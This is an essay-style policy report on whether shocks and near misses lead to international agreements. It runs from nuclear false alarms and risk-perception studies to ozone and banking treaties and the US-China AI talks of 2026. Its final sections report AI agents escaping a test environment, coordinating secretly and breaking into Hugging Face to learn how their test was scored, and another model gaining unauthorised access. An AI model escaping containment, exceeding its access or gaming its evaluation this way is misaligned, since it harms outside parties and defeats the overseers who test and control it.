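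Neither episode led to an agreement at the time. Later in November the Soviet delegation walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe because new American missiles had begun arriving there. The two governments did not agree to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers until 1987, or to notify each other of long-range missile launches until 1988. American senators had proposed such centres before the alarms of 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by the time the governments agreed to them. The alarms may have contributed to the agreements, but the change of Soviet leader fits the dates better.

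On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the Russians could tell that the rocket was not heading for their country. Norway had announced the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything.

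This time governments did agree on a remedy, though slowly. In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton announced that their countries would share data on missile launches. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers sat together at a temporary centre in Colorado in case the date change caused computers to raise false alarms. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would watch for launches together.

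The centre never opened. The two sides argued over taxes on the equipment and liability for any damage, and they did not settle these terms while both governments still wanted the project. Their relations later worsened. Ratification was not the obstacle, and the temporary centre had already shown that the idea could work. The 1995 alarm did lead to a signed memorandum, but Russian radar crews had no more help from American officers in identifying an unexplained rocket in 2001 than they had in 1995.

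### What secrecy does to a near miss

The public did not learn of Petrov's decision until the 1990s, so campaigners and scientists could not use the 1983 false alarm to argue for a remedy at the time.

Secrecy also affects how officials interpret an event. Those who know about a false alarm are often responsible for the system that produced it, and have reasons to treat it as a fault that their staff handled correctly. Outsiders cannot challenge that account, and foreign governments, which would have to sign any agreement, may not know the false alarm happened. When the facts come out many years later, officials can reply that they have replaced the equipment.

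A secret event can still influence a leader who hears about it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported that Moscow genuinely feared a Western attack, and his warnings reached President Reagan. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how much Soviet leaders feared the United States. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech, though it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from other pressures on him, including the coming election.

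Publicity is not enough either. The day after the Norwegian launch, Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, yet more than three years passed before he and Clinton announced their plan to share data. The public heard about the incident after it had ended harmlessly, which may have reassured many people.

### How people judge near misses

In the first experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space project. All the managers had made similar decisions, but their missions ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss that only luck had kept from failing. Both groups gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, and much lower ratings after a failure.

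In the second set of experiments, participants had to decide whether to take a risk with a spacecraft on Mars. Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data about how often the equipment failed, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. The same probability of failure felt less dangerous to its members, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

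*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports a similar result. Participants who learned that a home had escaped earlier storms by luck were less likely to buy flood insurance. In a second study, which varied the stated probability of damage, participants who learned of earlier near misses were still less willing to evacuate.

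A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they understand it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin tested this in 2012 with scenarios about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. According to their summary, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions.

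Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as evidence that they are safe, from "vulnerable" ones, which they take as evidence that disaster almost happened. If a storm leaves a house undamaged, the owner may conclude that the house is strong. The owner is more likely to see the near miss as a sign of vulnerability if there is evidence of the harm that nearly occurred. For example, a tree that crushes the car next to the house makes it easy to imagine the tree hitting the bedroom.

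A lucky escape can justify some reassurance, but usually only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official considers two possibilities equally likely: one in ten of a warning system's false alarms leads to war, or one in a hundred does. After one false alarm ends safely, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent. If the official had previously thought false alarms impossible, learning of one should increase their worry far more than its safe ending reduces it.

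By this reasoning, how Petrov's story is told matters a great deal. It can be told as a success, in which a well-trained officer recognised an error, or as a near failure, in which a satellite reported five missiles and the outcome depended on who was on duty. Three Mile Island can also be told either way, because the reactor melted but its containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

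Other research suggests that near misses do not always make people complacent. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina, many of whom had evacuated in 1996 for a hurricane that struck North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on whether they left for the next storm. House prices offer stronger evidence, because buyers were risking their own money. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite research on a county where, after a near miss, homes in flood zones lost 19 per cent of their value relative to homes outside them.

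### From individuals to governments

Most of these experiments asked people to make a single decision about an imaginary situation. But governments decide in groups, over months, with advice from specialists and pressure from interested parties. Dillon calls group decisions a logical next step for research. Nobody has shown which view is likely to prevail when half of a cabinet sees a near miss as a success and the other half sees it as a warning.

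Organisations may make the same mistake. NASA employees were no better than students at distinguishing luck from good management. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In one case the damage went a third of the way through a seal, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission of inquiry, objected that the seals should not have eroded at all.

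Leaders can make such mistakes less likely. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and his colleagues, which found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. An agency can act on that finding by itself, but no one has authority over all the states in a negotiation, and each government may have its own reasons for calling an event a success.

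The experiments also concern precautions that people can take alone, such as buying home insurance. A treaty requires agreement between governments, and a government that recognises the danger may still refuse to join because it distrusts a rival or expects to pay more than others. Misjudged risk may help explain why a near miss creates little demand for action, but it does not explain why the centre in Moscow is empty. Both governments had accepted that a false alarm was dangerous, but they then could not agree on taxes and liability.

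## Is a shock necessary, and what else has to be in place?

States sometimes make international agreements without waiting for a disaster. Between 1959 and 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments concluded treaties on Antarctica, outer space and biological weapons, none of them prompted by a catastrophe. These treaties mostly required governments to give up things they did not much want or had not yet started doing. A shock matters more where an agreement would require governments to spend money or give up secrecy or freedom of action, and even then it has often not been enough.

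### Agreements without a disaster

In the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them. There had been small clashes, such as one in 1952 when Argentines fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, hurting no one.

Scientists gave governments the occasion for the Antarctic Treaty. During the International Geophysical Year, a research programme in 1957 and 1958, twelve countries worked in Antarctica on the understanding that their stations would not affect anyone's territorial claim. The political scientist Oran Young notes in *The Arctic in World Affairs* (1989) that this gave Antarctic science a momentum that Arctic science had never had. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate,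 and all twelve signed the treaty on 1 December 1959. It demilitarised the continent, let the parties inspect one another's stations, and set the territorial dispute aside without settling it.

Even so, *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995), a survey of research on how states create common rules, uses Antarctica as an example of how agreement can take two decades or more. Antarctica's low military value also made the treaty easier to agree. In the 1950s the United States and Canada built radar stations across the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers, and there was no agreement to demilitarise that region.

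The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came more than nine years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which alarmed Americans but harmed no one. In 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and adopted a declaration of principles on the use of space. Both superpowers submitted draft treaties in June 1966. They were racing to the Moon and neither could be sure of getting there first, so both had reason to rule out territorial claims. American officials also saw little advantage in orbiting nuclear weapons when they already had missiles on the ground, which the treaty did not restrict. The negotiators took much of their text from the 1963 declaration, much as the drafters of 1986 worked from the IAEA's guidelines.

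Biological weapons were a slightly less clear case. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an American testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and the public reaction added to pressure for a review of American policy. But nerve gas is a chemical weapon, and states did not ban chemical weapons until the 1990s. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons later that year. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 because his advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The advisers also worried that cheap germ weapons would help poorer enemies. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

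That convention was easy to accept partly because it had no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the convention gave other states no right to send inspectors.

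Political occasions can also prompt agreements without a disaster. Levy and his co-authors attribute the 1979 Geneva convention on air pollution partly to the Soviet Union's wish to appear cooperative during wider talks on European security. These cases show that a shock is not necessary, but they are weaker evidence that states will give up something valuable without one.

### The ozone treaties

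Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were valuable to manufacturers, who used them in refrigerators, air conditioning, foams and spray cans, but they damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. States had begun working towards the ozone treaties before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, although popular accounts often present the hole as the shock that produced them.

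| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone |
| March 1977 | Experts meeting under the UN Environment Programme agree on a plan of research |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| January 1982 | Negotiations on a convention begin |
| 22 March 1985 | States adopt the Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs, and plan talks on a protocol |
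| 16 May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole in the journal *Nature* |
| 16 September 1987 | States sign the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC use by the end of the century |
| 1 January 1989 | The protocol enters into force |
| June 1990 | The parties agree to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and to set up a fund for developing countries |

States adopted the framework convention eight weeks before the discovery of the ozone hole was published. They had also already decided to negotiate a protocol, if possible by 1987, and they met that date. The discovery therefore cannot explain why the talks started or when governments planned to finish them.

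The ozone hole may have helped overcome opposition. In Vienna, the United States and its allies had wanted other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and neither side gave way. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, accepted international limits and indicated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later denied that the hole drove the negotiations, because scientists had not yet established what caused it. The first research flight results to strongly implicate CFCs came out two weeks after the signing in Montreal. But the hole could still have affected delegates without being discussed, since voters and company directors had also read about it.

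The shock had a clearer effect on what happened next. Once scientists had linked the hole to CFCs, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. *The Study of International Regimes* describes the early ozone rules as "grossly inadequate" but finds that the treaty system helped governments tighten them as knowledge improved. *Resilience to exogenous shocks in environmental management regimes in the Arctic* likewise treats the hole as an outside shock to an existing arrangement. The Montreal Protocol made tightening easier by letting a large majority of parties bring forward cuts in listed chemicals without a new round of ratification.

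### The financial crisis of 2008

The response to the 2008 financial crisis also depended on existing bodies, several of them created after earlier crises. Central banks set up the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, after a German bank failed in 1974. The G20 group of large economies and the Financial Stability Forum, where regulators compared risks, both began in 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia.

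The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Two months later, G20 leaders held their first meeting as a group, which they had previously left to their finance ministers. In April 2009 they replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a Financial Stability Board that had more members and a broader mandate. In September 2010 the Basel Committee's governing body agreed the main terms of new standards called Basel III. These raised the minimum for a bank's safest kind of capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Regulators also began scoring the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. Wilkinson and colleagues note in the Chatham House study of crises that a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

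None of these reforms required a treaty. Basel standards have legal force only once a country writes them into its own rules, so regulators could agree on them quickly without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. However, countries can adopt them late or only in part. Wilkinson and colleagues add that many poorer countries affected by the crisis had little say in the reforms, because advanced economies dominated the bodies that wrote them.

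### Young's hypothesis about shocks

In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), Young asks why states manage to create common rules for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar. He explains this mainly through "institutional bargaining", in which states look for terms they can all accept while none knows exactly what it stands to gain or lose. That uncertainty encourages them to look for mutual benefits instead of fighting over fixed shares. One of his hypotheses is that outside shocks or crises make success more likely.

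Young limited this claim to the creation of rules, noting that a shock might affect existing rules differently. He gave the example of northern fur seals. Their numbers fell sharply in the 1980s, and many people believed the decline led the United States to reject a protocol extending the treaty that managed them. American campaigners thought the treaty was inadequate for the new problem. Other arrangements have survived severe strain. *Crises and international cooperation* (2017) examines the Arctic after Russia's annexation of Crimea and concludes that countries which already depend on one another in many ways can preserve some cooperation.

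With Gail Osherenko, Young tested theories of this kind on a set of Arctic cases in *Polar Politics* (1993). The histories of those cases give the idea about shocks only partial support:

- **Fur seals.** Four powers agreed in 1911 to stop hunting seals at sea, after decades in which the herds had shrunk. This was a slow decline, not a sudden event.
- **Svalbard.** The First World War interrupted talks on governing these Arctic islands for six years. The treaty of 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914, so the war both delayed agreement and changed its terms.
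- **Polar bears.** Five Arctic countries signed an agreement in 1973 after years of concern about hunting, with no single crisis. Fikkan, Osherenko and Arikaynen (1993), in *Polar bears*, emphasise its simplicity.
- **The ozone layer.** A shock came in the middle of negotiations that were already under way.
- **Arctic haze.** Pollution from the south reduces visibility in parts of the Arctic more than smog does in Los Angeles, by Young's account. It built up gradually, and states made no separate treaty about it.

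The haze case fits the hypothesis, since there was neither a shock nor a treaty, but the polar bear case does not. Two years after *Polar Politics*, Young, Levy and Zürn reviewed the field and treated outside events as part of a wider context that can help or hinder negotiators and is hard to predict. They gave more weight to leadership by individuals, which they found at turning points in virtually every successful case. They also concluded that states can reach agreement by several routes, so a search for necessary conditions is likely to be "relatively fruitless".

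### Two recent lists

Writers on AI have nevertheless continued the search, because they want to know what governments should prepare. Ben Norman compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, and proposed five conditions that make an agreement after a warning shot more likely:

1. An institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring states together
2. Clear evidence of what caused the event
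3. Harm that crosses borders
4. Political incentives that favour cooperation
5. A technical or legal solution that is ready to use

Wilkinson and colleagues studied the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, and identified four factors that concern the response more than the event. People must see the incident as a collective crisis, and someone must have authority that others accept as legitimate. There must be established procedures for turning decisions into action, and the main parties' incentives must be similar enough to sustain the reform.

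Both lists include existing institutions and aligned incentives. They also resemble Kingdon's three streams, with institutions as the main addition.

Norman's third condition requires harm to cross borders. Wilkinson and colleagues go further and favour events that hurt all the major powers equally. Chernobyl's fallout did far more damage in Europe than in the United States, yet both superpowers accepted the treaties. Equal harm may matter more when governments must share large costs, as they did in 2008.

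Norman also wants the crisis to have an unambiguous cause, while the Chatham House study warns against crises that let governments blame one another. These conditions can conflict, because clear evidence often implicates a government whose signature the others need. The Soviet Union joined the Chernobyl treaties, which did not assign fault, whereas North Korea denied any part in WannaCry. It therefore seems more important for states to agree on the physical cause than on who should be punished.

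Only Norman lists a ready solution as a separate condition, although Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaty texts in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues include concentrated authority as a factor, but it applies better to banking than to treaties. A central bank can lend money overnight in an emergency, but no emergency power lets a president ratify a treaty for other countries.

### Comparing the cases

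The table scores the main cases on the conditions these lists suggest. "Ready text" means a draft or detailed guidelines existed before the shock. "Shared harm" includes shared danger, and "aligned interests" refers to the interests of the governments whose consent was essential.

| Shock and result | Ready text | Standing institution | Clear attribution | Shared harm | Aligned interests | Shock to signature | Shock to entry into force |
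|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic: safety at sea | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | 21 months | Nearly 21 years, as revised |
| Cuban Missile Crisis: hotline | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 months | 8 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis: test ban | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | By mid-1963 | 9 months | Under 12 months |
| Torrey Canyon: oil pollution | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 32 months | 8 years |
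| Three Mile Island | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No treaty | None |
| Chernobyl: warning and assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 months | 6 and 10 months |
| Chernobyl: reactor safety | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 8 years | 10½ years |
| Ozone hole: Montreal Protocol | Partly | Yes | After signature | Yes | By 1987 | 28 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Norwegian rocket: launch data centre | No | No | Yes | Yes | At first | 5 years 4 months | Centre never opened |
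| 2008 crisis: Basel III | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No treaty; standards in 2 years | Phased in from 2013 |
| Fukushima: proposed amendment | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No amendment | None |
| WannaCry | No | No | Disputed | Yes | No | No treaty | None |
| COVID-19: Pandemic Agreement | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Not yet open | No date |

A standing institution neither guarantees an agreement nor is required for one. Eight of the cases had one, and their results ranged from two treaties in five months to no treaty. States agreed to the Titanic convention and the hotline without a permanent body designed for the task. Clear attribution was not essential either, because states signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole.

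Aligned interests fit the results best, but partly because they are hard to judge separately from those results. A historian who knows that governments signed will look for the interests they had in common. The safest evidence is what governments said and did before they signed, as with the Soviet Union's change of mind about a partial test ban.

The atomic bomb is an example of a shock without aligned interests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of the years after Hiroshima, when leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the plan failed. One study in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became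 possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb.

### What so few cases can show

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only 13 rows, so most combinations never appear. The rows are also not independent, because two shocks appear twice and the guidelines written after Three Mile Island became the ready text after Chernobyl. The table also overrepresents famous events and leaves out secret near misses.

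Counting cases can prove little, for example about whether having a text ready speeds up agreement. Eight cases in the table ended in a signed agreement. The two that had a complete earlier text, the test ban and the first Chernobyl treaties, are both among the three fastest. If earlier drafts made no difference to speed, this would happen by chance about one time in nine. That is suggestive, but choosing a few different cases could change the result.

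A small set of cases can show that a condition is not strictly necessary, because one clear exception is enough, but even a dozen supporting cases cannot prove that it is always necessary.

Comparing similar cases also helps. Fukushima and Chernobyl have the same rating on the official severity scale, but they did very different amounts of harm abroad. The two Chernobyl rows involve the same accident, the same agency and most of the same governments, and differ mainly in how much the rules might burden those governments.

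That suggests both lists omit a factor, the burden the agreement itself imposes. Governments concluded the hotline, the partial test ban and the early warning treaty quickly, and each left them free to continue the activities they valued most. Governments sometimes accept burdensome rules after a shock, as they did for banks after 2008, but the failures at Vienna in 2015 and in the pandemic talks suggest that the burden matters at least as much as the scale of the disaster.

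### Rules made in haste

Speed has drawbacks too. Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener collected ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in *Policy Shock* (2017), and found that industrialised democracies responded in very different ways, from cosmetic changes to new agencies and stricter standards. They recommend permanent expert bodies that investigate crises and propose reforms, so that governments do not have to assemble a commission while people are arguing about blame.

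A proposal that is ready when a crisis comes can still be a poor one. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts in July 2002, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and within weeks of the discovery of a second large fraud at WorldCom. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that several of the act's rules on corporate governance were old proposals that campaigners had attached to the new problem, and that the available research gave them little support. Defenders of the act reply that it also created a much stronger regulator for auditors. Romano's criticism still applies to any strategy of preparing drafts for a crisis, because legislators in a hurry may not check whether a draft addresses what went wrong.

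Rules can also fit the last disaster too closely. After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators around the world required stronger cockpit doors that crews could lock from the inside. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may well have prevented other hijackings, but their designers had concentrated on threats from the cabin. The Eastland's extra lifeboats were a similar mistake.

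The risk of writing a rule quickly depends on what the rule is for. In 1986, drafters could safely write a duty to warn before they knew why the Chernobyl reactor had exploded, but a rule on reactor design written that summer would have been much riskier. Governments can therefore adopt rules on warning and assistance while investigators are still working, but have good reason to wait for the findings before setting detailed rules on prevention.

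## What have governments agreed since the AI incident of July 2026?

Governments have adopted no binding international rules on AI since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has said publicly who will run the channel or what they will report through it. In November six countries and ten companies signed a voluntary declaration in Paris. The incident may have influenced these steps, but the United States and China had already agreed in May to hold new talks on AI safety.

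### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and they took information that helped them score higher.

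METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers.

Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, and on 16 July it announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. Because OpenAI came forward, attribution took five days from the first announcement, compared with seven months after WannaCry.

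The breach was serious, but Booth describes its immediate consequences as limited and notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The incident fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden, it revealed possible future harm, and officials and the public learned of it at about the same time.

Many people, including OpenAI, called the incident a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, called it "an important wake-up call". But an OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down another internal system that had escaped its restricted environment. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had reported in April that its Mythos model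 had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Anthropic found out when the model emailed one of its researchers.

At least one case crossed a border. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, a model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The intrusion gives Australia a somewhat better argument for a duty to warn than foreign governments had after Three Mile Island, even though the known harm was slight.

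### Enforcement under national laws

OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version that first passed the legislature would have covered the attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final law.

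Authorities have since turned to other laws. In October the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, among other things, according to CBS News. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

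The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests.

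The AI Act applies in 27 countries, so it is the nearest thing to an international response with legal force. But legislators adopted it in 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers then. The July incident therefore did not create the powers, though it gave the Commission a reason to use them.

National enforcement may change how companies test their models, much as American regulators changed how power companies trained reactor operators after 1979. But only an agreement between governments could oblige the United States to warn Australia or China about an escaped model, or give American officials the right to be told about a Chinese one.

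### The US–China agreement of September

The United States and China came closest to such an agreement. The main events around it were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic releases Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| May | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Beijing, and their governments agree to new talks on AI safety |
| 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclose the break-in |
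| 18 September | CNN reports that an AI error almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship |
| 20 September | Senior officials meet in New York for trade talks, which also cover AI |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16 November | The United States further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

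Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, described the May agreement on 11 July, five days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the evidence for the agreement does not depend on hindsight. Chow reported that the release of Mythos had increased worry about AI in both countries, but that the governments had announced few details of the talks.

Chow also quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who valued dialogue partly as a way to learn about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities. Eisenhower valued test-ban inspectors for a similar reason.

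The United States and China had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the two sides approached those talks differently. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, and Beijing seemed to treat the talks as part of stabilising relations, somewhat as it had treated climate talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and Washington put more weight on national security and governance of the technology.

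In 2026 economic officials took over the US-China talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published an account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese government continued to call it AI.

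Those few sentences commit the two governments to meet again and to set up a channel, but do not oblige either to report an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the governments to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The hotline memorandum of 1963, though also short, was more specific.

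Chinese commentary identified the same gaps. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, reported that the governments had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. China insisted on reciprocity and did not want the United States to set the reporting threshold alone.

Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short, so the governments had left specific problems for November. The remark appears in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It argues that a policy window has opened, and that the governments should now agree on:

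- what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control
- which incidents they must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens if a government fails to report

An agreement on all three points would be stricter than the Early Notification Convention of 1986.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the US and China would use the Shenzhen dialogue to share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents should be reported or what either government should do after an alert. They had also not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

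EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country might mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The article does not mention the incident channel.

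The next day Bessent announced a further understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would leave out many routine uses. Xinhua reports Xi's general appeal for human control but no agreement on military decisions. The idea predates the July incident, since President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

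On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as set for that month. By early December, neither government had announced that the round had taken place. Officials may have discussed AI privately in Shenzhen, but there is no public sign that the channel has staff, thresholds or procedures.

The American and Chinese governments can still lawfully hide AI incidents from each other, as they could the day before Hugging Face announced the attack.

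### What produced the channel

The AI passages in the September announcements do not mention Hugging Face or any other incident. The case that the attack helped cause the agreement therefore rests on the timing and content of the agreement.

The attack probably did not prompt the dialogue, which the governments had already agreed to in May. It is more likely to have prompted the incident channel, which is absent from Chow's account of the May plans. When Bessent described the coming talks in September, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) connected the planned hotline with shared concern about major risks such as runaway agents. The attack had just given officials a well-known example of that risk. But Ruhl had already proposed an AI incidents hotline between the two countries in 2024.

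The error that CNN reported on 18 September is a rival explanation. According to Huxiu's summary, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring, during the war with Iran, to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

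Huxiu presents this near miss as the direct cause of the channel, but acknowledges that neither government has linked the two. The timing lends some support to the claim, since the New York talks began two days after CNN's report. But two days is very little time to conceive of a channel and put it on the agenda, so the report more likely strengthened a plan that officials already had. Some American officials had known about the error for months.

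At the summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ship incident explains this agreement better than the escaped agents do. A military line would help if American forces were about to board a Chinese ship by mistake, whatever the cause. An alert about a company's escaped agents would need to come from civilian officials who understood the model.

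Trade probably mattered more than either incident. During the visit, the two leaders extended a trade truce by two months and continued working to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. ABC News reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. An AI dialogue was a useful result to announce because it required little of either side and avoided the hardest dispute, which was over controls on chip exports to China. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative had said those controls were not on the agenda.

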